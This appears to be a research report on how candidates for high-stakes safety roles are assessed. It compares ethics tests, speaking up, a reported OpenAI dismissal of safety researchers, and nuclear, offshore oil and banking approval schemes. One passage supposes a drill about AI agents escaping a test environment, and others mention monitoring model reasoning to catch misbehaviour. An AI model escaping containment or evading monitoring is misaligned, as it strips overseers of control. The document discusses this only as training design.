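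Faking is a smaller problem than one might expect. In *The Susceptibility to Faking of the Defining Issues Test* (1975), students asked to give the most moral answers they could did not raise their scores. But in *The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation* (1983), conservative and moderate students scored higher when Emler, Renwick and Malone asked them to answer as a political radical would. The students evidently understood the postconventional answers but ordinarily preferred others. A company that used this test to hire might therefore select partly for politics, which would be unfair and would narrow the range of views among its reviewers.

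Candidates can now also get help from language models. In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay and colleagues (2023) gave the test to several models, and GPT-4 scored about as well as a typical graduate student. An employer would therefore learn little from a test taken at home, where candidates could use a model to answer it.

The test is useful for research on groups, and perhaps for finding out whether a course has improved moral judgement. It is too weak to decide whether one particular person should review releases. It also doesn't try to measure whether that person would notice an issue or stand by a conclusion under pressure. (Employers use other questionnaires, known as integrity tests, to predict theft and absence.)

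### Does ethics training change what people do?

In *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985), Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma combined 55 studies that used the Defining Issues Test. Courses built around discussing dilemmas raised scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, so a typical participant scored higher than about two-thirds of people who had not taken the course. Ordinary academic courses had almost no effect. *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts, Medeiros and colleagues, 2017) covered 66 studies of courses for scientists, with about 10,000 participants, and found a moderate benefit that seemed larger in newer courses.

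Most of these studies measured knowledge, attitudes or reasoning, often soon after the course. Few measured what people did at work, which is what an employer would most like to know. Misconduct is hard to measure because it is rare and people hide it.

One of the best tests of behaviour is *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), in which Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 philosophy students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. They then checked receipts from the campus dining cards that some of the students used. In the meat group, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%. It did not change in the other group.

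The change is real but modest, and the students risked nothing by ordering the vegetarian option. Schwitzgebel and Rust's earlier paper, *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), compared professors of ethics with other professors on behavior such as voting, answering students' e-mails and giving to charity. The ethicists held stricter views on some of these questions, but overall they behaved no better. Years of studying ethics do not seem to be enough by themselves to make people behave better.

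Research on AI ethicists, whom companies hire to advise on such questions, has mostly tried to describe the job. Olivia Gambelin argues in *Brave* (2021) that an AI ethicist needs courage above all, because the ethicist is often the only person in the room whose job is to object. *Who is an AI Ethicist?*, by Cocchiaro, Morley and colleagues, proposes a competency framework that covers the profession's expertise, skills and profiles. Neither set out to test whether people who fit its description behave better on the job. Such profiles can help a company write interview questions, but they don't give it a reason to reject a candidate who doesn't match.

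*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) presents the most recent training framework. The framework teaches people to identify ethical concerns about an AI system, connect each concern with a general requirement such as privacy or accountability, choose practical measures, and reason about conflicts between requirements. It has one version for people who design systems and another for people who review them.

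A session lasts three hours. After half an hour of theory, groups of up to seven people spend 90 minutes on a realistic case, using a checklist of questions and a catalogue of possible measures, and then defend their choices to the other groups. Critics say such checklists encourage box-ticking, so the trainers tell participants to argue about the questions and add their own. The exercises have no single correct answer. One conflict Prégent and Grinbaum mention is that monitoring a model's written reasoning can help oversight but may create cybersecurity problems.

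The framework mainly trains noticing and judging. In pilot sessions, participants struggled to match the concerns they found to the right requirement. That finding is useful for improving the course, but an employer can't learn from a pilot session whether the same people would recommend a delay when their manager wants a release. The time limit makes the sessions even less informative about this, because groups discuss conflicts between requirements only if there is time left.

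### Speaking up is a skill and a risk

Researchers use the term "employee voice" for raising concerns or suggestions with people who could act on them. Employees often stay silent instead. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% remembered at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Many feared that colleagues would see them as troublemakers, or thought that nothing would change.

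People also follow rules about speaking up that nobody has taught them. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson found that employees commonly believe they should not embarrass a boss in public, go over the boss's head, or raise a problem without solid data or a solution. The belief about data is bad for safety work. Boisjoly could not quantify how dangerous the cold was, but he was right to speak up.

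Whether people speak up depends heavily on their team. Amy Edmondson defined psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is safe for taking interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake. She measured it by asking team members how far they agreed with statements like "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". Her study of 51 teams at a manufacturer, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), found that the safer teams asked more questions, discussed errors more, and performed better. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis of 136 samples, also linked psychological safety to learning and performance.

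Most of this evidence is correlational, so good performance may make people feel safe, as well as feeling safe improving performance. Counting reports can also mislead an assessor. In an earlier study of hospital wards, Edmondson found that the better-led wards reported more medication errors, probably because nurses there were willing to admit them. A team at an AI company that never reports a concern is therefore not necessarily well managed.

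Training in how to speak up has given mixed results. *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (Pian-Smith and colleagues, 2009) reports that trainee anaesthetists challenged senior doctors more often and better in a simulator after they were taught to challenge a doubtful decision twice before taking further action. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomised trial with 71 experienced anaesthetists, in which the trained group did no better than the control group. Habits may be harder to change after years in the job, which is an argument for teaching reviewers early.

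Interviewers will learn very little by asking candidates whether they would speak up. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange asked students what they would do if a researcher wanted them to persuade their friends to join an unethical experiment that could cause panic and hallucinations. They could comply, refuse, or report the researcher to an ethics committee. Only 3.6% thought they would comply, and 64.5% said they would report him. Of 149 other students who actually faced the request, 76.5% complied and 9.4% reported him. Personality tests did not distinguish between those who complied, refused or reported him.

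A role-play in which a senior colleague dismisses the candidate's concern should be more informative than a question, though candidates know that nobody can punish them for what they say in it.

Outside the simulator, people can be punished for speaking up. After Allan McDonald told the Challenger commission about the launch decision, Thiokol took away his responsibilities and restored them only under pressure from Congress. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined large American corporate frauds. Of the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress, or had their duties changed significantly. The figure is based on the whistleblowers' own claims, and it concerns serious fraud, so it does not apply to someone who questions a test result in a meeting.

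Speaking up can also fail. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote in a letter, citing *The New York Times*, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter. The executives reportedly answered that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If this account is accurate, the company did not act even though the employees had the capacities that Rest describes.

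### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential paper on reading models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and both had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

On September 1, the news site The Information published an article claiming that a new technique made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began to look for the source of the leak. The fullest account of what followed is a *Wall Street Journal* report, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff suspected that the three researchers had leaked model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and asked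 them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had switched on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with him. A week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help with its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Its statement of October 9, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, cites violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' own letter. The company told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman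 said OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals. She added that the company did not object to Wang's access to an executive's e-mail in itself. OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and says it forgives mistakes made in good faith and had championed these three. It agrees with their letter that companies must preserve the ability to monitor models.

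The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company and received no written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. He calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. Balesni says the company complained that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to the executive's inbox, which it had given her for recruiting and had not removed when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive e-mail by mistake and reported it at once. In their letter, the three deny being The Information's source and say they discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to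 Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. In its public statements, OpenAI does not say that the three were The Information's source, and the researchers don't deny using Signal or opening the e-mail. Neither account includes the facts that would settle the matter. When OpenAI defended the dismissals, it had not disclosed which information each person mishandled, who received it, or which rule this broke, and it had not described the further breach of trust. The exact terms of Balesni's permission to speak to Greenblatt are not public, and the disappearing messages may be unrecoverable. In their letter, the House members asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal, and requested answers by November 13.

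### Courage or a breach of trust?

Suppose a safety researcher thinks his company is about to make a dangerous mistake, so he uses a chat that deletes itself after a day to send an outside expert a two-page proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable. If his manager has approved the contact and the proposal contains nothing secret, he has used the expertise that his company needed and probably made himself less popular.

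Now suppose the manager approved only a conversation about a past incident, and the proposal makes sense only to someone who knows about an unreleased design. The researcher has the same motive and sends the same two pages, but he has broken a promise. The self-deleting chat, which looked prudent in the first case, now looks like concealment.

An act can be both courageous and a breach of trust, because courage depends on what people risk and why, while a breach depends on what they have promised. In Rest's terms, someone can give safety the highest priority and still judge badly how much an outsider may know. Someone can also have good reason to break a confidentiality rule if the danger is serious and nobody inside will listen, and whistleblower laws protect some such disclosures. A company that treats every breach as disloyalty will lose people it needs, but if companies cannot trust their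 own staff with secrets, they will give outside evaluators less access.

To tell these cases apart, an assessor would first need to see the information and know whether the recipient already had it and what the rules were at the time. According to the researchers' letter, as reported by Financial Express, OpenAI was developing internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, the "clear policies" may have become clear only afterwards. Anthropic has set a firmer rule for its staff, who may share information with METR's embedded team except in categories such as model architectures.

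Wang says she told the executive straight away. If the executive confirmed this, it would count in her favour, because people who mean to hide something do not usually report it to their managers. Disappearing messages are much weaker evidence, since both a careful researcher and a leaker would use them.

The assessor would also have to examine OpenAI, which had its own conflict of interest because it was investigating people who had criticised it. A good check would be whether it had dismissed other employees who handled similar information in a similar way but had never complained about safety. If it had only warned them, the researchers' suspicion would look much stronger. thezvi, who leans towards the researchers, grants that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for keeping the details private. Balesni himself says part of him would rather believe that tired and overly suspicious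 people simply bungled the inquiry, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

A company considering one of the three as a reviewer could ask for the surviving messages and speak to the managers who approved the outside contacts. If it could get neither the messages nor the managers' accounts, it should not count the dismissal as evidence of courage or dishonesty.

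## How do nuclear power, offshore oil and banking approve people for high-stakes roles?

AI companies largely choose for themselves who reviews and approves a release. In some older industries, employers don't have full control over who fills high-stakes roles. In the United States, operators need an individual federal licence to work the controls of a power reactor unsupervised. British oil companies have platform managers handle several mock disasters in front of an assessor. British banks need a regulator's approval before a new chief executive takes over.

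In each of these schemes, someone observes only some of a person's relevant abilities and takes the rest on trust, usually relying on the employer's word.

### Three Mile Island: operators who had passed the test

Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, so the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. A light on the control panel had gone out when the valve received the signal to close, even though the valve was still open, so the operators thought it had closed.

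Their instruments also showed the water level rising in one tank of the cooling system while the pressure fell. They had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps, and about half of the reactor core melted.

The operators at Three Mile Island had met the official standard before the 1979 accident. According to *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of a presidential commission under John Kemeny, licence candidates at the plant had scored above the national average on the regulator's examinations. They had also practised on a simulator, but it could not show the water level rising while the pressure fell, as happened in the accident. The examination may have been a fair test of routine operation, but it had little validity for judging how well operators would handle the accident.

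The operators were not unusually bad at their jobs either. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and the crew there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo about the danger, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and their operators, raised the pass mark from 70% to 80%. It also required every plant to have a shift technical advisor with a degree in engineering or science, or equivalent training, who had studied how reactors behave in accidents. The operators would work the controls while the advisor stood back and tried to understand what was happening. The NRC thus added judgement to the control room without having to test anyone for it. From 1985, plants could save a salary by giving the advisor's job to a qualified senior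 operator, though this made the role somewhat less detached.

In 1982, Congress told the NRC to set requirements for simulators, and new licensing rules followed in 1987.

### How the NRC licenses a reactor operator

Those rules are still in force, though much amended. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* gives the text as of July 2026. An operator works the controls, and a senior operator may also direct other operators.

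The nuclear plant that will employ an applicant must ask the NRC to test them, since people cannot apply on their own. The plant must also certify that the applicant has finished its training and that it needs them. During training, each applicant must make at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, at the plant or on a simulator that matches it. A physician examines the applicant, and the employer certifies the result to the NRC.

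Operators must correctly answer at least 60 of the 75 multiple-choice questions on their written examination, according to the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*. Senior operators answer 25 more questions and must get at least 80 of the 100 right, including at least 18 of the extra 25.

The applicant then takes an operating test, in which examiners walk them through the plant and watch them operate the simulator. The test samples from 13 topics. Most are technical, such as reading alarms and keeping the reactor cool, but one is working as part of the control room team, and another is the responsibility for deciding whether to activate the emergency plan.

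The employer may write the tests, subject to the NRC's approval. Under *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021), examiners first check every item of a proposed operating test. In one worked example, they find fault with 4 of 15 tasks and 3 of 33 simulator events, or 14.6% of all items. According to NRC slides on the standards, a regional office may fail someone who would normally have passed, if one of their mistakes would have had serious consequences for safety and the NRC's operator licensing office agrees. Such a rule makes sense for any job in which one bad decision can outweigh many good ones.

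An applicant who fails can try again after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

The licence covers a single plant and lasts up to six years. To keep it active, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who works fewer must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming. Operators requalify in cycles of no more than 24 months, each with a comprehensive written examination, and take an operating test every year. The employer usually gives these tests, though the NRC can give its own. Operators also have a medical examination every two years. If an operator develops a permanent condition that makes them unfit, the employer must tell the NRC within 30 days of learning of the diagnosis.

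The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests reactor operators' knowledge and performance directly before first licensing them. Later it relies much more on the employer, which certifies at renewal that the operator has been safe and competent. Simulator tests can't show how operators behave on a quiet night when they think nobody is watching. On March 31, 1987, six days after publishing its new licensing rules, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because licensed operators had been sleeping on duty.

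The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence for false statements, drug use, wilful violations or any conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation. But a licence also expires when the operator leaves the plant, or when the employer decides that the operator no longer needs one. An employer could therefore end the licence of an operator it considered troublesome, even if nobody had found the operator incompetent. A licence on these terms would do little to protect an AI reviewer's independence.

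The absence of core melts at large American power reactors since 1979 is weaker evidence for operator licensing than it looks. By 1979, American reactors had built up roughly a tenth of the operating years they have today. If the risk per year of operation had never changed, a single melt would still have had about a one in ten chance of happening that early. If the risk did fall, better training is only one possible cause, because the industry also rewrote its emergency procedures and redesigned its control rooms. Every plant has licensed operators, so there is no group of plants without them for comparison.

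### What a reactor has that an AI model lacks

The rules list 27 manoeuvres and breakdowns for reactor operators to rehearse where they apply to the plant, from an ordinary start-up to a broken steam pipe. Operators rehearse 12 of them every year and the rest every two years. Engineers can write such a list because they know how a reactor works and have seen most of the ways it goes wrong. An AI company would struggle to list 27 ways its next model might fail, and would have less reason to think the list complete.

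The simulator is an even bigger obstacle. Trainees can make their five required changes in power on a simulator only if it models the real reactor's most recent fuel load. A comparable simulator for AI release decisions would have to reproduce how a new model behaves with millions of users, and a company that could build one would have little need for human judgement about the release.

The NRC has a mild version of this problem with new plants, whose operators need licences before the plant is finished. It acknowledges that it is hard to walk applicants through an unbuilt plant, or to have them practise changing its power without a simulator. But the physics of a new reactor is at least familiar.

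The NRC is also starting to relax licensing requirements for some operators. Part 53, a new set of optional rules for advanced reactors, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Some of these reactor designs meet the safety criteria without relying on anyone to act in an accident, and the law firm Perkins Coie explains that such plants can use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones.

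The rules for existing plants are changing too. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of slides from February, says the agency is revising the operator rules as part of a wider package on reactor licensing and oversight. In September the agency proposed a broad overhaul, described in much the same way, as gHale reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) also proposes less frequent random drug tests for most of the industry's employees.

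Part 53 is based on the reasonable principle that the state needs to examine a plant's operators less when the plant's safety depends less on what they do. By the same principle, people who make AI safety decisions need more scrutiny, because AI developers can't yet show that their models are safe regardless of what those people do.

### Piper Alpha: the manager who gave no orders

Reactor operators mostly follow procedures. The manager of an offshore oil platform has to decide what to do when the procedures no longer fit the situation, which is closer to what a decision-maker at an AI company faces.

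On July 6, 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform about 110 miles from Aberdeen, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked and exploded. AIChE's *Piper Alpha Case History*, which condenses the official inquiry's report, records that 165 of the 226 people on board died, as did two members of a rescue crew. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, presented the inquiry's report, by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, to parliament in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

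Every platform has an offshore installation manager, who takes command in an emergency. The plan on Piper Alpha was for everyone to gather in the accommodation block and leave by helicopter, but smoke soon made a landing impossible. The manager had a distress call sent and then did very little. Survivors told the inquiry that men shouted at him for instructions and he had no answer. Most of the survivors had ignored the plan and found their own way to the sea. Cullen concluded that more people would have survived if someone in charge had led them out of the accommodation.

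The manager died too, so nobody could ask him what he had been thinking. The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years*, surmised that he probably knew the crew could not reach the lifeboats, and that this may have contributed to his panic. Decisions that others had made long before had also put him in a terrible position, and a better manager could have saved some of the crew but not the platform. Earlier that year a company engineer had warned that a large fire could destroy the platform's structure within 10 to 15 minutes, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Lord Cullen Piper Alpha investigator*. Management did not accept this, and it had rejected undersea shut-off valves and fireproofing as impractical.

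The managers of two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, were in no danger themselves that night. Their platforms shared pipelines with Piper Alpha, and both kept producing after the managers knew it was on fire. Claymore's manager continued for most of an hour while he tried to consult his superiors onshore, although a colleague on the platform had urged him to stop. He had the authority to shut down and could see the reason to, but stopping would have cost his company money and he did not know how bad the situation was. An AI company's duty manager deciding whether to take a popular model offline would be in much the same position.

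### How offshore managers are assessed

Cullen recommended that companies select managers for their ability to command, and that managers regularly practise emergency decisions, including the decision to evacuate. *Selecting Managers for a Hazardous Environment* draws on interviews with managers at 38 oil and gas companies about how the companies chose and trained the people who ran their platforms. A related study, which the engineering information group FABIG summarises, compared managers' personality test results with their performance in a simulated emergency. The sample was small and the researchers called the findings preliminary, so companies could not rely on the test to choose managers.

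The offshore oil industry chose to assess candidates by watching them. OPITO, which sets the industry's training standards, has one called "Controlling Emergencies", and commercial training centres carry out the assessments.

According to 3t Training Services' *OPITO Offshore Installation Manager (OIM) Controlling Emergencies Competence Assessment*, the employer must first declare, with evidence, that the candidate keeps their platform ready for emergencies and has the required knowledge. The assessment then takes two days in a simulator that reproduces the main features of the candidate's own platform. According to Petrofac's *Offshore Installation Management (OIM) Controlling Emergencies (Assessment)*, the assessor first explains the criteria, and the candidate and their team run practice exercises with a full debriefing after each. They then handle three or four formally assessed emergencies.

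The psychologist Rhona Flin set out the original criteria in *Sitting in the Hot Seat* (1996). The manager must stay ready, assess the situation and act on it, keep up communications, delegate, manage the team's performance, and deal with stress in themselves and others. An older version of the standard, UK Standards' *Controlling emergencies*, also requires managers to know how people misjudge danger, for example through a false sense of security or excessive caution.

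Suppose a gas alarm sounds and one crew member is missing. A rescue helicopter is forty minutes away, and the wind is blowing smoke towards the place where everyone has gathered. There may be no correct choice between launching the lifeboats now and sending two people to look for the missing man. But the assessor can see whether the manager asks how fast the smoke is moving, puts someone else in charge of organising the search, and decides in advance when to stop waiting. Airlines use similar behavioural markers, but these focus mainly on a manager's decisions.

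The company that runs an offshore platform appoints its manager, can remove them and remains responsible for ensuring that they are competent. RelyOn Nutec's *OIM Controlling Emergencies* describes performance in the simulator as a major factor in judging that competence. Passing the simulator assessment doesn't give someone a licence. Britain's safety regulator can act against the company, but it doesn't approve individual managers.

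It is hard to say whether the assessments have saved lives. Since Piper Alpha, British waters have had no platform disaster on that scale, but Cullen made 106 recommendations, and in the same few years the industry also fitted better valves, wrote safety cases and got a new regulator. The best argument for the assessment is that it tests what the manager of Piper Alpha could not do.

An emergency simulator is a less convincing test of what went wrong on Claymore. Candidates know an emergency is coming, and shutting down simulated wells loses no revenue. Claymore's manager had to recognise that an ordinary evening had turned into an emergency, then accept the lost revenue from stopping production. To test that, the exercise would have to begin as routine work and include several false alarms, so that stopping every time also counted as a mistake.

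Most of this could work at an AI company. The simulator doesn't need to model every pipe, because the manager mostly receives reports, alarms and phone calls. Maersk Training's *Person in Charge (PIC) Assessment* says assessors can work remotely. An AI company could put a manager in a room and send them messages about an agent that has escaped its test environment. It would be harder to decide how the simulated incident should respond to the manager's actions. People know roughly how fast a fire spreads offshore, but they know less well what a group of escaped agents would do after responders revoked half their credentials. The exercise would therefore partly test whether the candidate shares the designer's guesses.

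### Senior bankers: named responsibility and yearly certificates

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it very hard to hold the failed banks' leaders to account. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wrote in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that top bankers had dodged accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime replaced the old approval system at banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms.

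A bank that wants a new chief risk officer first checks that the candidate is "fit and proper", meaning honest and reputable, competent, and financially sound. It checks criminal records, asks past employers for references, and writes a statement of responsibilities setting out what the person will answer for. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, then decides on the application with the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Officials may interview the candidate, but they mostly judge the record the bank has put together. There is no examination or simulator test.

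The bank also keeps a map of who is responsible for what, so that every important task has an owner. AI companies could copy this part most easily, and many need it, because Stelling and colleagues often found it unclear who had the final say.

At the next level down, the bank itself, rather than the regulator, must certify each year that people whose jobs could seriously harm customers or the firm are fit to do them. One such job is approving the deployment of trading algorithms, which may be the closest current law comes to requiring a certified person to approve a software release. But the certificate is only the employer's word, and a manager could sign many of them without assessing anyone.

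If a bank breaks the rules, the regulators can fine the senior manager responsible for the area where it happened, provided they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had put the burden of proof on the manager, but the government dropped this before it took effect. The regulators can also withdraw their approval or ban somebody from the industry. The bank can refuse certified staff a new certificate.

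The case of TSB, a British bank, shows what "reasonable steps" can mean. In April 2018, TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system in one weekend, and many of them could not get into their accounts for days. The PRA later fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready to run the system, because he had relied on the supplier's written assurance without properly testing it. He did not need to be able to repair the software himself to question that assurance before the launch. The regulator could describe his failure precisely, because the bank had put his responsibilities in writing.

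Another case casts doubt on how much approval guarantees. In 2018, the regulators fined Jes Staley, then the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit. He kept his job and the regulators' approval, which may have discouraged others at Barclays from raising concerns.

The evidence that the regime works is mostly opinion surveys. About 95% of the firms that the PRA surveyed for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But they were answering their own regulator about rules they had spent a good deal of money on. Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SM&CR to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026) reports industry feedback that the regime is broadly effective but unnecessarily burdensome. Nobody has shown that banks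 fail less often because of the regime, and big bank failures are probably too rare for anyone to show this soon.

The government and the regulators now want to halve the regime's burden. FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists the first changes, which came in April 2026. For example, criminal record checks now stay valid for six months instead of three (Forvis Mazars, *PS26/6*, 2026). Firms also get more time to apply when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, and they no longer have to certify one person for several overlapping jobs (Jones, *FCA announces changes to streamline senior managers regime*, 2026). Bigger cuts need legislation (HFW, *Key update on SM&CR reforms*, 2026).

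HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) also proposes cutting the regulators' deadline for deciding on senior managers from three months to two. This would change little, because the FCA already decided 94.7% of applications within two months in its latest quarterly figures (FCA, 2026), and the PRA 98%. It would be more useful to know how often the regulators later regretted approving someone than how quickly they decided.

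This scheme would be the easiest of the three to apply to AI because it needs neither fixed procedures nor a simulator, but it would also test the least. A regulator could require OpenAI to name the person who accepts the remaining risk of a release, and could fine that person for ignoring a bad safety review. The regulator would need other evidence to judge beforehand whether the person was competent.

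### Screening for trustworthiness

The American Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, guards against a different risk, that a very skilled person with access to a warhead may be drunk, desperate or working for a foreign government. eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* describes the department's safeguard as "a system of continuous evaluation" for people with access to nuclear explosives and certain materials.

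Every year, a supervisor reviews each person, medical staff assess them, a manager evaluates the results, and the department checks their security file. Each person also takes random drug and alcohol tests, each at least once every 12 months. Some posts may require a lie-detector test, according to FindLaw. DOE's *What Is the HRP?* adds that the psychological evaluation includes a written test every third year.

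Only the drug and alcohol tests measure anything directly. The rest depends on whether supervisors and colleagues notice a change in someone and are willing to report it. The lie detector adds little. At the department's request, the National Research Council reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) and judged the method too inaccurate for screening employees.

If a concern comes up, managers can immediately take the person off sensitive work. The person can then ask for a hearing. DOE's *Human Reliability Program* (2018) clarified the hearing procedure and who has to prove what. This matters because a false alarm can end a career. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed say they did not even get a written explanation.

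The armed forces run a similar programme for people who handle nuclear weapons. The physician Herbert Abrams found that it removed about 5,000 people a year in the mid-1970s, roughly 4% of those in it. It may have caught many dangerous people, or removed many harmless ones for drinking and bad debts. Nobody can tell how many of them would ever have misused a weapon. The programme can also miss widespread dishonesty. In 2014, the Air Force discovered that dozens of missile officers at a base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests, or had known about it and kept quiet. They had all passed the reliability screening. The pass mark was 90%, but their commanders treated anything below 100% as a failure, which gave even competent officers a reason to cheat.

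### Should biology laboratories do the same?

In 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before he could stand trial. Politicians asked whether everyone who worked with dangerous pathogens should go through the same kind of screening as nuclear workers.

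The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended against a national programme of this kind in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). It found little evidence that such screening can predict who will misuse a pathogen. It also feared that good scientists would leave the field if they had to accept psychological testing and checks on their private lives. Fewer people would then work on vaccines, and the loss to public health could outweigh any gain in security. The board preferred to strengthen the existing background checks and encourage laboratories to take responsibility for their own staff.

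There is a good reply to this. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later went through Ivins's medical records and concluded in 2011 that his history should have kept him away from anthrax. He had told therapists about plans to poison people. He had also signed a waiver that let the Army see his records, but nobody had followed it up. On this view, laboratories need somebody to read the files they already have the right to see. But the panel knew what Ivins was supposed to have done when it read those files. It's much harder to say how many other scientists have alarming records and never hurt anyone. (This is the usual difficulty with screening for something very rare, since most of the people it flags will be harmless.)

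Some jobs at AI companies resemble a weapons technician's. An engineer who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could give a foreign government something worth billions. Regular checks on people in these jobs may be reasonable, though the checks would have the same weaknesses as those used for nuclear workers.

The board's objection is stronger for safety reviewers. AI safety has few experienced people, and some of the best are awkward employees who talk to outsiders and distrust their own management. Colleagues in a weapons laboratory may agree fairly well on what unreliable behaviour looks like, but at an AI company, a file entry that might look like unreliability, such as "repeatedly challenged a launch decision", could describe the reviewer the company most needs. If the manager whose launch she challenged also writes her yearly reliability review, the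 programme could remove the people it was meant to find.

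## How does safety engineering establish that its practitioners are competent?

Engineers who build safety systems, like people who approve AI models, can't measure some of the failures they most fear. Suppose a sensor on a chemical tank is meant to close a valve before the tank overflows. If such sensors wear out at random, past failure rates give a fair estimate of how often this one will fail. But if the designer set the cut-off level too high, the sensor will work perfectly and the tank will overflow every time. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and they usually can't estimate its probability.

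Generowicz (2013), in *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment*, cites a count that attributes at least 90% of 35 major industrial incidents between 1987 and 2012 to multiple systematic failures. Most systematic failures start with a human error in specification, design, installation or operation, so safety engineers try to prevent them partly by controlling who does the work. Unlike reactor operators, these people generally don't need a state licence, and their employer decides whether they are competent.

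### How competence became a requirement

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that people rely on for safety, such as the emergency shutdown on a gas platform. Some industries have their own versions, including IEC 61511 for chemical and oil plants. The International Electrotechnical Commission's first edition (IEC, 1998) put "Competence of persons" in an informative annex, so it was advisory.

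The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, made it mandatory for companies to ensure and document that everyone with responsibilities for a safety-related system is competent for their specific duties. The greater the consequences of a failure, or the newer the design, the more rigorously the company must specify the competence it needs. The relevant abilities include leadership and decision-making as well as engineering knowledge. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* point out that companies must also keep assessing people after they first qualify.

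The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Voting on the edition's first part closed on November 13, 2026, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists more detailed competence requirements among the changes.

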